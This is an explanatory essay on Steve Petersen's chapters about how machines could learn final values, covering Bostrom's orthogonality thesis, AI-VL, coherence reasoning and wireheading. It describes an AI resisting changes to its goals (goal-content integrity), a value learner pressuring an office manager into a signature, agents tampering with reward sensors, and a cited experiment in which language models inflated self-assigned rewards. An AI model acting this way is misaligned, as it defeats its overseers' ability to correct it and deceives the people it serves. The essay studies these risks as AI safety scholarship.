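# Steve Petersen's "Machines Learning Values": learning final goals through coherence, and the orthogonality thesis

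## 2012 to 2014: Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and the puzzle of learning a final goal

Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, has written two linked chapters on how a machine could learn what to value: *Superintelligence as superethical* (finished in 2016, published in 2017) and *Machines learning values* (2020). In the first, Petersen predicts that a machine that has to learn a complicated goal may well become ethical in the process. In the second, Petersen grants that a machine could have any goal at all and proposes a design for a machine that would learn human values.

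Both chapters respond to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom writes about superintelligence, meaning a machine far more intelligent than people. If such a machine had goals unlike ours, it could do enormous harm without any malice. The standard thought experiment is the paperclip maximizer, a machine whose only goal is to make more paperclips and which treats people as raw material for them. It raises the general question of whether becoming more intelligent limits what goals an agent can have.

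### Final goals and the orthogonality thesis

An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps to achieve a further goal, while a final goal is something it seeks for its own sake. Petersen illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself for a few hours. It learned to protect its queen, but it will sacrifice the queen when doing so wins the game, so keeping the queen is an instrumental goal and winning is a final goal. People's goals have the same structure. Someone may want money for a vacation, want the vacation in order to relax, and want to relax in order to feel good, but have little to say about why they want to feel good.

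In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) put forward the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If intelligence and final goals are the two axes of a graph, each point stands for a possible agent. One such agent is a brilliant machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and another is a brilliant machine whose only final goal is to find more digits of pi.

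In the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Some philosophers use "rational" in a richer sense, on which a fully rational being could not have just any basic preference. Bostrom does not dispute this usage. A machine that was not rational in that sense could still be superb at achieving its goals, and that skill is what determines its effect on the world. Similarly, even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them feels moved to act on them, a machine could plan impeccably while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp them.

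The words "more or less" in the thesis allow for some odd cases. A very simple system may not have the memory for a complicated goal, and a clever machine that urgently wants to be stupid will soon become so if it can modify itself. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, and some are so unwieldy that they would cripple the agent, such as a goal that takes twenty years to consult. Armstrong sets both kinds aside and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. Anyone who denies this must hold that, for some goal, a whole society that badly wanted to build an efficient machine with that goal must fail, even with a million years and huge resources, which is hard to believe of a goal like making paperclips.

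The words "in principle" limit the thesis to a claim about which agents are possible. Bostrom adds in a note that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal, whether an arbitrary one or one that respects human beings, may be far from easy in practice. Armstrong likewise points out that particular teams will build the first such machines, using particular methods and aiming at a narrow target, so for designers the thesis is mainly a warning against trusting intelligence to supply good goals. The thesis leaves open which agents are likely, and Petersen's 2017 forecast addresses that question. Someone can accept the thesis in full and still think that most of the machines people would actually build will end up in a particular region of the graph.

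The thesis builds on David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without an existing desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact without acquiring a new final goal. But Hume's theory is controversial, and Bostrom does not want to depend on it. The philosopher John Danaher explained the threat to the thesis in a review that appears in *Superintelligence 9*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's work. If certain true beliefs motivate anyone who holds them, and smarter agents have more true beliefs, then a smart enough agent must have certain goals and cannot have others.

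Bostrom has three replies. An agent's standing desires might be strong enough to override any such belief. A highly intelligent agent might not have those beliefs. Or someone might build a system so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire. Danaher expects a committed moral realist to reject the first reply, since on that view moral beliefs should override desires. The second is harder to defeat, because Bostrom needs only the possibility of an excellent planner that lacks the relevant beliefs. Danaher still leans toward some version of the objection, but thinks the stakes are high enough to proceed as if the thesis were true.

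Bostrom's idea of goal-content integrity also bears on learning. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if its future self still pursues them, so almost any agent has an instrumental reason to stop anyone, itself included, from changing them. This does not apply to instrumental goals, which a sensible agent revises constantly, and there are exceptions even for final goals. An agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will trade with it, or change a goal to satisfy or frustrate someone who cares what its goals are. It might change its goals because it already wants to become more compassionate. It might also drop part of its goals if storing that part takes more resources than its likely effect justifies.

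Humans seem much more relaxed about letting their values drift. Bostrom suggests that this is often because people do not know precisely what their final values are, and so want to improve their beliefs about them. This differs from wanting the values themselves to change, although people may find it hard to tell which of the two they want.

### Why nobody can write the goal down

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) turned from what goals machines might have to how people could give a machine a chosen set of values as its final goals. This is the value-loading problem, and one difficulty is timing. A machine that is still unintelligent may be unable to represent any value that people care about. By the time it is superintelligent, goal-content integrity gives it a reason to resist changes to its final goals.

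To write a machine's values in at the start, a programmer needs a general rule, because a table saying what to do in every possible situation is infeasible for anything much more complicated than tic-tac-toe. The standard rule is a utility function, which scores how good each possible state of the world is. For each available action, the machine multiplies each state's score by the probability that the action leads to that state, then adds up the results. It picks the action with the highest total. No real machine could do this exactly, but it could approximate it.

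Suppose the programmer wants the machine to promote happiness. Bostrom points out that no programming language has "happiness" as a basic term. Defining it through other abstract terms, like "the enjoyment of human potential", doesn't solve the problem, because the definition must eventually be written in terms of mathematical operations and the contents of memory registers. Bostrom thinks people underestimate this difficulty for the same reason they underestimate the difficulty of vision. Seeing feels effortless, but finding the pepper jar in the kitchen takes an enormous amount of computation. Human values are also easy to have but very hard to spell out. Direct coding might work for someone who wanted the digits of pi and was indifferent to every other consequence. Bostrom considers it hopeless for putting any plausible human value into a machine meant to act on its own as a superintelligence.

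In a critique reproduced in *Superintelligence 20*, another post from the reading group, Ernest Davis objected that understanding ordinary human ethics is one of the easier problems in AI, since a machine that could manipulate people as well as Bostrom fears would already need to understand their morals. Davis suggested picking some admirable dead people, letting the machine read their biographies, and telling it to do nothing most of them would have seriously disapproved of. Davis has a point about understanding, since a machine need not get its moral concepts from hand-written definitions. But a machine can know what people disapprove of without having a final goal of avoiding it, and Davis's instruction only helps if the machine already cares about following it as intended.

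Bostrom lists paperclips alongside the digits of pi as the kind of simple goal that would be easier to program than human values. In his 2017 chapter, Petersen replies that even "maximize paperclips" is radically underspecified. It leaves open whether staples or C-clamps count. It also leaves open whether to count clips 20 nanometers long, too small to hold anything that would reasonably count as paper, clips so flimsy that they snap when used, or exact copies in a computer simulation.

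These sound like quibbles, but a machine that is trying to make as many paperclips as possible would have to settle every one of them. One of Petersen's questions carries most of the danger. Suppose the machine makes clips exactly like the ones on a desk today, but nobody can ever use them, because it is busy turning all the paper and all the people into more clips. Do those count? If a paperclip has to have some chance of being useful, the maximizer becomes a good deal less threatening. Nor does it help to scan a sample and tell the machine to make more things like this one, since someone still has to say *like* it in what respect. (Its shape? Its history? The dust on its surface?)

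Petersen thinks this worry is implicit in Bostrom's own cases of "perverse instantiation", in which a machine satisfies the letter of its goal in a way nobody intended. For example, a machine told to make people smile paralyzes their facial muscles. If Petersen is right, a machine would need to learn most goals that are even a bit abstract, not just noble ones like justice or happiness.

### AI-VL: acting on a guess about the goal

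Instead of having its values written in, a machine could work them out from experience, which is called value learning. Dewey (2011) proposed a model of this kind in *Learning What to Value*, and Bostrom adapted it under the name AI-VL. *Superintelligence 21*, also from the reading group, compares value learning to wanting to help a friend without knowing what the friend needs. The person acts on their best guess and keeps trying to find out more.

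AI-VL does this with a whole collection of candidate utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ and so on. For each one it has a probability that this candidate is the right one, and it scores a possible world by averaging over the candidates. In Petersen's version, with the notation slightly simplified, the estimated value of a world $w$ is

$$\hat{U}(w) = \sum_i U_i(w)\,P(U_i \text{ is the right function} \mid w)$$

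Here $U_i(w)$ is the score that candidate $i$ gives to world $w$, and $P$ is the probability that candidate $i$ is right, given that $w$ is the actual world. The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected utility, using these averages as the scores.

For example, a machine might be unsure what its makers meant by "paperclip". $U_1$ counts all clips and $U_2$ counts only usable ones. World A contains 100 unusable clips, and world B contains 40 usable ones. For simplicity, the probabilities are the same in both worlds.

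| | World A: 100 unusable clips | World B: 40 usable clips |
|---|---|---|
| Score under $U_1$ (all clips) | 100 | 40 |
| Score under $U_2$ (usable clips only) | 0 | 40 |
| Average with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 | 30 | 40 |
| Average with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 | 50 | 40 |

If the machine assigns probability 0.3 to $U_1$ and 0.7 to $U_2$, the expected value of world A is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30. World B is worth 40 at any probabilities, because both candidates assign it that value, so the machine prefers B. At even odds, A rises to 50 and the machine prefers A, with its useless clips. The preference switches when the machine's probability that $U_1$ is right passes 0.4, though the candidates themselves stay the same.

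The formula includes the condition "given $w$" because the probabilities can differ between worlds. What the makers meant is a fact about the world, so $U_2$ deserves more weight in a world where they ordered the clips for an office than in one where they wanted scrap metal. Beliefs about the world therefore affect how goals are scored. Petersen later finds a risk here too. The machine could drift toward whatever goals are easiest to satisfy, which the 2020 chapter calls "thinkful wishing".

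AI-VL differs from reinforcement learning, the common method in which a machine learns to maximize a reward signal. Suppose an owner calls some of a machine's actions "friendly". According to *Superintelligence 21*, a reinforcement learner might come to care about hearing the word, and would gain from tricking the owner into saying it. A value learner treats the word as evidence of something else, and tricking the owner would only make that evidence less reliable. One commenter on the post was unpersuaded, arguing that a machine trained on the owner's verdicts could just as well learn that the goal is to get the verdicts. The objection is fair against a badly built value learner. The model assumes that the machine already treats the verdict as evidence, and doesn't explain how to make it do so.

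Another problem is that the calculation is, in Bostrom's words, "wildly computationally intractable". Something also has to determine what makes a utility function the *right* one. Bostrom calls this the value criterion, and gives the example of a machine whose task is to realize the values described in a sealed envelope. The machine does not know what is in the envelope, but it can make guesses about the person who wrote it. It would also have little incentive to hurt that person, since doing so would probably not realize the values in the envelope.

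### Hume's dilemma

Has the machine with the envelope learned a final goal? People seem to learn theirs. Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, and Petersen says readers think that Scrooge's values have changed and that he is better for it. But Petersen also gives a short argument that no agent can learn a final goal, and calls it Hume's dilemma because it supports Hume's view that beliefs cannot change an agent's goals unless the agent already has some other goal.

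Suppose the paperclip maximizer changes its final goal. If it has a reason, the paperclip goal must fall short by some standard the machine already accepts. That standard then looks like its real final goal, and paperclips were only a means to it. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and so isn't learning. On this view, Scrooge wanted to be happy all along and only found a better way to achieve it.

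The 2020 chapter gives a more mechanical version of the puzzle. Petersen argues that learning requires feedback, which measures the distance between how things are and how they should be. If a cosmic ray happened to improve someone's brain, they would not have learned anything, because the change did not come from feedback. For an instrumental goal, a higher goal determines how things should be. AlphaZero's goal of keeping its queen, for example, serves the higher goal of winning. A final goal has no higher goal to set that standard. Reinforcement learning does not solve this problem. Bostrom says that such a machine learns increasingly accurate estimates of what leads to reward, but its final goal, the reward itself, does not change.

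AI-VL runs into the same trouble. When the clip-making machine shifts its probabilities from even odds to 0.3 and 0.7, it is responding to evidence about which function meets the value criterion, and the criterion stays the same. Bostrom accepts this. "Learning does not change the goal," he writes; it changes only the machine's beliefs about the goal. That might be enough for safety if someone can state the criterion. But a criterion precise enough to pick out human values may bring back the complexity that made direct coding hopeless. A complex final goal has too many details for anyone to program in advance, and a machine that could correct its way toward one would need a standard for the corrections, which would already be its final goal. Petersen eventually answers this difficulty by appealing to coherence, the overall fit among an agent's beliefs and goals.

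## 2017: the argument that a superintelligence would probably learn ethics

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen plays devil's advocate against Bostrom. He thinks that learning a complicated final goal amounts to reasoning about it, and that this reasoning could lead a machine to ethics. The chapter is a forecast about machines people might build, not a design for one, and Petersen gives the forecast only about a 30% chance of being right.

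The argument has six premises. Petersen takes the first five from Bostrom and adds the sixth:

1. Typical final goals are underspecified. (From Bostrom's cases of "perverse instantiation".)
2. A machine has to learn an underspecified final goal. (From Bostrom, whose proposals for giving a machine human values all involve learning.)
3. The best way to learn a final goal is to seek coherence in practical reasoning, meaning reasoning about what to do. (From Bostrom, whose favored method is AI-VL.)
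4. Practical coherence requires an agent to be consistent with its own future final goals. (From Bostrom's idea of goal-content integrity.)
5. This consistency covers the agent's future self and also any other agent that carries on its goal. (From Bostrom's idea of a teleological thread.)
6. The consistency also runs backward, to the intentions of whoever gave the agent its goal. (Petersen's own addition.)

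Petersen concludes that a superintelligence that has to learn a complex goal will largely respect the intentions people share for it. To conclude that such a machine would be ethical, one must also accept that respecting such a wide range of goals simply is ethical reasoning.

### Scrooge and specificationism

Hume's dilemma implies that Scrooge wanted happiness all along. Petersen replies that "happiness" is too vague to be Scrooge's real final goal. Aristotle remarked that calling happiness the chief good "seems a platitude". Wanting to be happy isn't enough for Scrooge to decide whether to count his money or send his clerk a turkey. He first has to work out what a happy life would consist of, and that is hard to distinguish from working out what he ultimately wants.

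The philosophers Aurel Kolnai and David Wiggins developed a view of this kind, now called specificationism, on which people can reason about their final ends by making vague ends more precise. On this view, Scrooge's new values are a more precise version of an end he already had. Petersen judges whether the new version is better by its coherence, meaning how well it fits with everything else Scrooge believes and cares about. Scrooge remembers the parties of his youth fondly and dreads dying unmourned, and generosity fits with both better than hoarding does. Petersen considers this standard substantive enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself, because an agent must already have some beliefs and desires to fit together.

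This is a reasonable answer to the dilemma, because it shows how someone could have a reason to change a final goal without appealing to a higher goal. But the result depends on what else the person cares about, so someone with different memories and attachments could reason just as carefully and become more of a miser.

A machine would refine its goal in the same way. If its goal both demands and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometers long, it has to find a way to break the tie. If it learns that some material does not exist, it has to drop the goal of making clips from it. Its goals also affect its beliefs, since a machine that wants strong, light clips has a reason to study materials science. Petersen counts AI-VL as coherence reasoning because beliefs and goals influence each other there too. Bostrom could object that the criterion for the right utility function never changes in AI-VL,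 whereas any belief or goal can be revised in coherence reasoning.

### Coherence as a sum of weights

"Coherence" is a vague word, but Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997) defined it precisely in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*. Petersen cites their definition as a good place to start. It begins with a set of elements, such as beliefs, goals and possible actions. Pairs of elements that support each other have a positive constraint, and pairs that conflict, such as going to Paris and going to London at the same time, have a negative one. Each constraint is weighted by its strength.

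The task is to accept some elements and reject the rest. A division satisfies a positive constraint when both elements fall on the same side, whether accepted or rejected. It satisfies a negative constraint when the two fall on opposite sides. The score of a division is

$$W = \sum_{\substack{\text{positive pairs}\\ \text{on the same side}}} w_{ij} \;+ \sum_{\substack{\text{negative pairs}\\ \text{on opposite sides}}} w_{ij}$$

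where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the constraint between elements $i$ and $j$. The most coherent division is the one with the highest $W$. It need not satisfy every constraint, since that may be impossible.

As an illustration (the numbers are invented), take a machine that is working out what counts as a paperclip. It considers four elements:

- P: tiny useless clips count.
- Q: a clip must hold paper.
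- E: the designers wanted to hold paper.
- G: make as many as possible.

P and Q conflict with weight 3. Q and E support each other with weight 4. P and G support each other with weight 2, because tiny clips are easy to make in bulk. The machine continues to accept E and G and has to decide about P and Q.

| Accepted, besides E and G | P–Q (negative, 3) | Q–E (positive, 4) | P–G (positive, 2) | Total | Total if Q–E has weight 1 |
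|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q alone | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Both P and Q | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| P alone | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the original weights, the machine accepts Q alone and makes clips that hold paper. If the weight between Q and E falls to 1, accepting P alone scores highest, with 5, and the machine makes useless clips. It still accepts that its designers wanted to hold paper, but gives that fact less weight in deciding what to make.

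Coherence does not supply these weights. Wright's critique of the model, *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, describes it as computing a function that takes the network of elements and its constraints as input. Someone, or some earlier process, has to provide them. The result also depends on which elements are held fixed. If the machine could also reject E and G, it could satisfy all three constraints and score 9 either by accepting Q and E and rejecting P and G, or by doing the reverse. Swapping the accepted and rejected sides never changes a score, so the two outcomes are equally coherent by this measure.

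Finding the best division is also hard. With 100 elements there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible divisions, more than a million trillion trillion. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that the general problem belongs to a class for which most computer scientists believe no efficient exact method exists. Good approximate methods do exist. A superintelligence would probably cope with this difficulty, but the wrong weights from its designers would be a bigger problem.

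### Caligula and Hortense

Some philosophers argue much more directly from coherence to ethics. Christine Korsgaard, following Kant, argues that anyone who values anything has to accept morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), she reasons that people give their goals value by choosing them, so they are incoherent unless they value the capacity for rational choice in themselves and in everyone else. If this is right, and if intelligence requires coherence, every superintelligence will be ethical.

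In *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), Gibbard replied to Korsgaard that a thoroughly coherent Caligula, an emperor who aims to maximize suffering, seems possible. Sharon Street agrees, and adds that such a Caligula would have reasons to torture people, because an agent's reasons depend on the values it happens to start with. James Lenman rejects that conclusion, arguing that agents have to integrate their commitments over time and deliberate with others, and that this rules out torture for fun. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even Lenman attributes Caligula's failure to political collapse, not to a flaw in his reflection.

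None of these philosophers is discussing Petersen, but Caligula is an obvious problem for any argument that coherence leads to ethics. Petersen answers that a superintelligence would also have certain "arcane but crucial beliefs" about agents and their goals, and that these beliefs and coherence would together be enough for ethical behavior. This answer does not rely on Korsgaard's argument.

The first step toward those beliefs is Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he never cares about what happens to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday, though when Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit concluded that some final goals are irrational. Bostrom replies that such a man could still be excellent at planning, which is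 all that "intelligence" means in the orthogonality thesis.

Petersen thinks the man would be bad at planning, and illustrates this with Street's version of the character, Hortense, who books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anesthetic. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself. She might hire thugs to drag her to the appointment, but her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plan. Street describes her as "a person at war with herself". In Petersen's view, she changes her final goals twice a week, which violates goal-content integrity, and her plans do not treat her as a single agent. Petersen infers that agents are by nature unified over time.

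Street, however, was defending indifference to future Tuesdays, and also described a coherent case of it. Because of some strange evolutionary history, a man called Indy becomes as calm as a Buddhist monk every Tuesday. He still feels pain then but does not mind it. His plans never conflict, since he doesn't mind the Tuesday operation before, during or after it.

In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Chappell (2009) argues that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because his pain had stopped bothering him. Chappell then offers him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, with a machine that makes the Tuesday pain feel as bad as it would on any other day. Indy shows that he cares about Tuesday suffering if he picks Wednesday, and he no longer seems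 reasonable if he picks Tuesday. Petersen accepts Chappell's point about the dungeon and grants that Indy is coherent, since all Indy ever avoids is the distress that pain normally causes.

Chappell also describes a third man, whose psychology is the same every day and who gives suffering no weight if it happens on a Tuesday. Chappell finds him no less irrational, but says this is an intuition. The third man is a harder case for Petersen than Hortense, because his preferences never change and he never plots against himself. Unity over time rules out goals that keep switching, but it doesn't rule out a terrible goal that stays the same, such as a paperclip maximizer's.

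### From copies to makers

Petersen next notes that a program can copy itself, switch bodies and swap memories, so there may be no fact about which later program is the same one that made a plan. Bostrom suggests that in a population of such programs it might make more sense to count teleological threads, each united by a shared goal, than individuals. Petersen calls a future self or descendant in the same thread a "successor", and a past self or ancestor a "predecessor".

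Thomas Nagel and Parfit both tried to extend people's concern for their own future selves into concern for others. The standard objection is that people who sacrifice for their own future are compensated later, but people who sacrifice for a stranger are not. Petersen points out that this objection needs a clear distinction between people, which is hard to maintain for copied software.

But a thread consists of agents with the same goal. A paperclip maximizer would help its copies because they make paperclips, and could treat everyone else as raw material. Fuzzy boundaries between copies do not give it a reason to care about anyone with a different goal, so they support much less concern for strangers than Petersen needs, unless the strangers' goals somehow become part of the thread.

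Petersen's premise is that a machine would direct its successors toward its goals. He argues that such a machine can see that its predecessors, beginning with its human designers, directed it toward theirs. It can guess why people want more paperclips and why at some point they would stop wanting them, so it would settle on making *useful* paperclips. Petersen says that learning its predecessors' goals is "at least highly relevant to" learning its own, and may be the same thing.

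This premise is the weakest of the six. A machine has an obvious reason to keep its successors' goals consistent with its own, since they will then achieve what it wants. It has no such reason to keep its own goals consistent with its makers', because serving their goals only helps if it already wants what they wanted. A woman may know that her parents had her so that someone would take over the farm, and even understand their reasons, without having a reason to become a farmer. If Street is right that reasons depend on an agent's starting values, the designers' intentions matter to a machine only if its starting values give them weight. In the paperclip illustration, this is the weight between Q and E.

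Petersen's argument is stronger when a machine is still unsure of its goal. Someone who finds half a recipe in a kitchen will naturally ask what the cook was trying to make. A machine with half a goal might similarly treat its makers' intentions as evidence. But this works only if the machine assumes the right goal is the one its makers had in mind. If it instead completes the goal in the simplest way, it may choose the tiny clips.

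The same point limits Petersen's answer to Caligula. A coherent Caligula could accept everything Petersen says about persons and copies without changing his goal, since he wants as much suffering as possible and does not care whose it is. These beliefs put pressure only on an agent whose goal is unsettled and that already gives some weight to what others want.

### Everyone's goals

The designer might also be a mad scientist who wants to turn everyone and everything into paperclips as revenge on her first boss at an office supply store, in which case respecting her intentions would be a disaster. Petersen replies that the scientist has predecessors too, and that the machine won't be able to sharply separate her goals from other people's, especially while it is still learning. It therefore has to consider everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks that forming one's own goals by seeking coherence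 among those of all creatures "plausibly just is ethical reasoning".

Petersen notes that this resembles Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly the proposal that a machine should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. It also resembles John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust moral principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. Petersen adds that both utilitarians and Kantians recommend some kind of impartial reasoning over one's own goals and those of others.

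People's goals conflict, and Petersen expects the machine to handle this as it handles conflicts within its own goal. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, a paper about Street's theory that does not discuss Petersen, shows why this may be difficult even when the conflicting judgments belong to one person. On Street's account, when two judgments conflict, the more deeply held one wins. Someone who wants a bowl of chili but is allergic to the nuts in it has more reason to stay healthy than to eat it, because staying healthy fits with so much else in their life. But suppose a confused diner judges both that they ought to have the soup instead of the salad and that they ought to have the salad instead of the soup. If they hold the two judgments equally weakly, the theory implies that they have no reason to choose either dish.

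Conflicts between people are harder still, because two people can each hold their own goal as deeply as possible. If nine people want to take a tenth person's house, a machine that satisfies as many goals as it can will help the nine. It could protect the tenth by giving some goals more weight, or by ignoring greedy and cruel ones. Those are sensible ethical rules, but coherence alone would not provide them, so the machine would need them before it started. Thagard and Verbeurgt, who hope to treat democratic decisions as a coherence problem, say that the details remain to be worked out. They also mention Kenneth Arrow's proof that standard assumptions in economic models of social welfare are jointly inconsistent.

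### Simple goals and the 30% estimate

Petersen concedes that the argument does not apply to a machine with a simple goal that it does not need to learn. Someone might define a paperclip by its exact alloy, shape and range of sizes, say nothing about how to make one, and tell the machine to maximize their number. If that were enough to produce a superintelligence, Petersen writes, "we would still be in serious trouble".

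Petersen is inclined to doubt that such a machine is possible. The means available to an agent may partly determine what its goal is. A superintelligence has an enormous range of means, so perhaps none of its goals could be truly simple. Or perhaps a simple reward signal could never give rise to a mind. Petersen offers these as possibilities and doesn't defend them at length. The first seems to confuse a goal with the plan for achieving it, since winning at chess has a short definition but can be done in a vast number of ways.

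Petersen estimates "about a 30% chance" that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, because several plausible claims are much less plausible in combination. Petersen does not show a calculation, but a simple one gives the same figure. If the six premises were independent and each had an 82% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be

$$0.82^6 \approx 0.30$$

Adding the claim that respecting everyone's goals amounts to ethical reasoning, also at 82%, would lower the overall probability to about 25%. The premises are not independent, since anyone who accepts that consistency extends to copies is more likely to extend it to makers. Lower confidence in each could therefore still give 30% overall. But 82% is much too high for the premise about makers, and putting that one at 50% lowers the product of the six to about 19%.

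Petersen had expected a figure higher than 30% before reading Bostrom's book, and guesses that Bostrom's own would be considerably lower. Petersen thinks that even a 30% chance that the argument is right should change how people spend money on AI safety, because the money could instead save people from starvation, and because too much caution could delay a friendly superintelligence that might end famine or cure cancer. Petersen still wants people to "tread very carefully", because there is a 70% chance that the argument is wrong.

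## 2020: how a machine could learn one complex value from many simple ones

In *Machines learning values*, Petersen calls the 2017 chapter the best comfort he could find in response to Bostrom, but "pretty cold" comfort. He now takes the danger for granted, so the 2020 chapter offers a design instead of a forecast. He considers it mere anthropomorphism to think that no intelligence could want paperclips above everything else.

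The design has to solve three problems, which Petersen takes in order of increasing difficulty: how a machine can learn a final value at all, what determines which value it has learned, and which values people should want it to learn. He sets aside the question of whether machines have values in some deeper sense. A machine that acts exactly as if it wanted paperclips above all else would be just as dangerous whether or not it had values in that sense.

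### Learning a final value

Since learning depends on feedback, Petersen infers that anything that learns has some representations with indicative content, which describe the world as beliefs do, and some with imperative content, which direct action as desires do. Many representations have both kinds of content. The goal "Gather the purple berries" directs an animal's movements and is also a hypothesis about how to get enough food. If the berries turn out to have no nutritional value, the hypothesis was wrong and the animal can drop the goal. Hume's dilemma arises again for final goals because they have no such indicative part for experience to correct.

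Bostrom answered that only the machine's beliefs about its goal change, as with the sealed envelope. Petersen is willing to call this learning a final value, provided the goal starts out mysterious enough to the agent. He thinks people's goals are like that, which is why they sometimes discover what they value by watching their own behavior. A more practical instruction than the envelope would be "do what humans would find most rewarding". In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine tries to infer this from people's behavior, but later proofs show that behavior alone does not determine what someone values.

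Petersen has misgivings about deliberately giving a potential superintelligence a vague goal, but he thinks a precise goal must be worse. A paperclip maximizer is no safer for having a perfectly predictable final goal. A goal simple enough for people to program directly would almost certainly differ from human values.

This kind of learning also risks circularity. If beliefs can reshape the final goal, and the final goal directs what the agent does with its beliefs, the agent needs some way to decide which to change. The philosopher Henry Richardson asked whether people can deliberate like this "without an umpire". Petersen points out that they do it all the time. Someone who wants grapes that are out of reach may look for a ladder or stop wanting the grapes. Someone who sees a tiny flying elephant will distrust their eyes if they have just taken a hallucinogen, but may revise their view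 of elephants if they are visiting a secret genetics laboratory. In each case they make the change that conflicts least with their other beliefs and desires.

In 2017, Petersen thought coherence was too formal to be a goal. He now says that maximal coherence could count as the agent's "true, final, fixed, unlearnable goal", and so as the umpire. This concedes something to Hume, since the agent still has one standard it never revises. But Petersen denies that any agent could seek coherence purely for its own sake. The agent has to seek coherence among wants it already has, such as a want for food or for images of paperclips. Otherwise it could become perfectly coherent by discarding every want that conflicted with another.

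### Wireheading and thinkful wishing

An agent that fits its beliefs and goals to each other can cheat by manipulating either one. It can manipulate its beliefs by tampering with its reward or input signal, so that it gets the reward without doing the task. This is called wireheading, after experiments in which rodents stimulated their own pleasure centers through electrodes in their brains. A machine rewarded for seeing paperclips could tape a photograph of a huge pile of them to its camera. A more resourceful one could feed the image file directly into its circuits.

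Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, produced a simple form of this in two small language models that graded their own work. When the grade was also the reward, one model's reward for summarizing news articles rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With outside grading, its accuracy was about 0.20. The models overrated their summaries by 0.92 when their grades set the reward, and by about 0.55 when their grades had no effect on it. They could cheat just by writing down a high number, so the experiment does not show that a model would find a hidden way to tamper. But the inflation was far worse for summaries than for judging whether a film review was positive (about 0.20), and "make people happy" is at least as vague as "write a good summary".

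An agent can change what it wants to match what is easy to get. Petersen calls this thinkful wishing, the converse of wishful thinking. People do it when they decide that the grapes they can't reach were probably sour. AI-VL has a reason to do it too, because its probabilities for the candidate utility functions depend on what the world is like, and its actions change the world.

Take the clip-making machine again, which preferred 40 usable clips to 100 unusable ones while it gave $U_1$ (all clips count) a probability of only 0.3. Now suppose that the machine can also pester the office manager into signing a form that says "any clip will do". In a world with the signed form and 100 unusable clips, the evidence gives $U_1$ a probability of 0.9, so the score is

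$$0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 0 = 90$$

Since 90 is more than the 40 that the usable clips are worth, the machine gets the form signed and makes useless clips, without having learned anything about what the manager wanted.

Making the machine judge every plan by its present probabilities would not solve the problem. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* shows why with the example of a drone delivering a sandwich. The drone does not know whether its customer is at home or at work, but it can find out with a little effort. If it judges plans by its present utility function, which is evenly divided between the two destinations, both look equally good and checking looks like a waste. To see any point in checking, it has to judge plans by the utility function it will have afterward, but this also makes the signed form look attractive to the clip machine.

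A careful reasoner would give no weight to a signature it had extracted itself. An updating rule that takes evidence at face value would count the signature anyway, and a rule that recognizes every kind of tampering is hard to write. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) had already described agents that avoid asking a question about their values, or ask it in a way that will get the answer they prefer. Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) then proved that an agent which treats reward as evidence about the right utility function, with no further restriction, has the same incentive to wirehead as an ordinary reinforcement learner.

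Their example is a chess program with two hypotheses about what it should value. Losing is worth −1 under the correct hypothesis and 1 under the perverse one, and a neutral position is worth 0 under both. The program gives the correct hypothesis a probability of 2/3. It can also lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only the perverse hypothesis fits that report, so the program would become certain of it and value the loss at 1, and it therefore throws the game.

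Everitt and Hutter's fix is to allow an action only if the rewards the agent expects to observe match the rewards that its beliefs about the utility function predict. If the program rigs the sensor, it is certain to observe a reward of 1, but it believes there is only a 1/3 chance that losing earns a 1, so this is not allowed. Losing without rigging the sensor is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than the neutral position. The program can still learn from what it observes, just as someone who decides to look in the fridge should revise their estimate of whether there is milk only after looking. The same rule would stop the clip machine from choosing a plan that guarantees a signature confirming that any clip will do, because it thinks there is only a 30% chance that this is true.

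Everitt and Hutter proved this for an agent that acts once and receives one reward. The designer also has to make the agent's two sets of predictions agree whenever its sensors are accurate. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether their framework captures everything that matters about wireheading. Petersen cites the result and also worries about how general it is.

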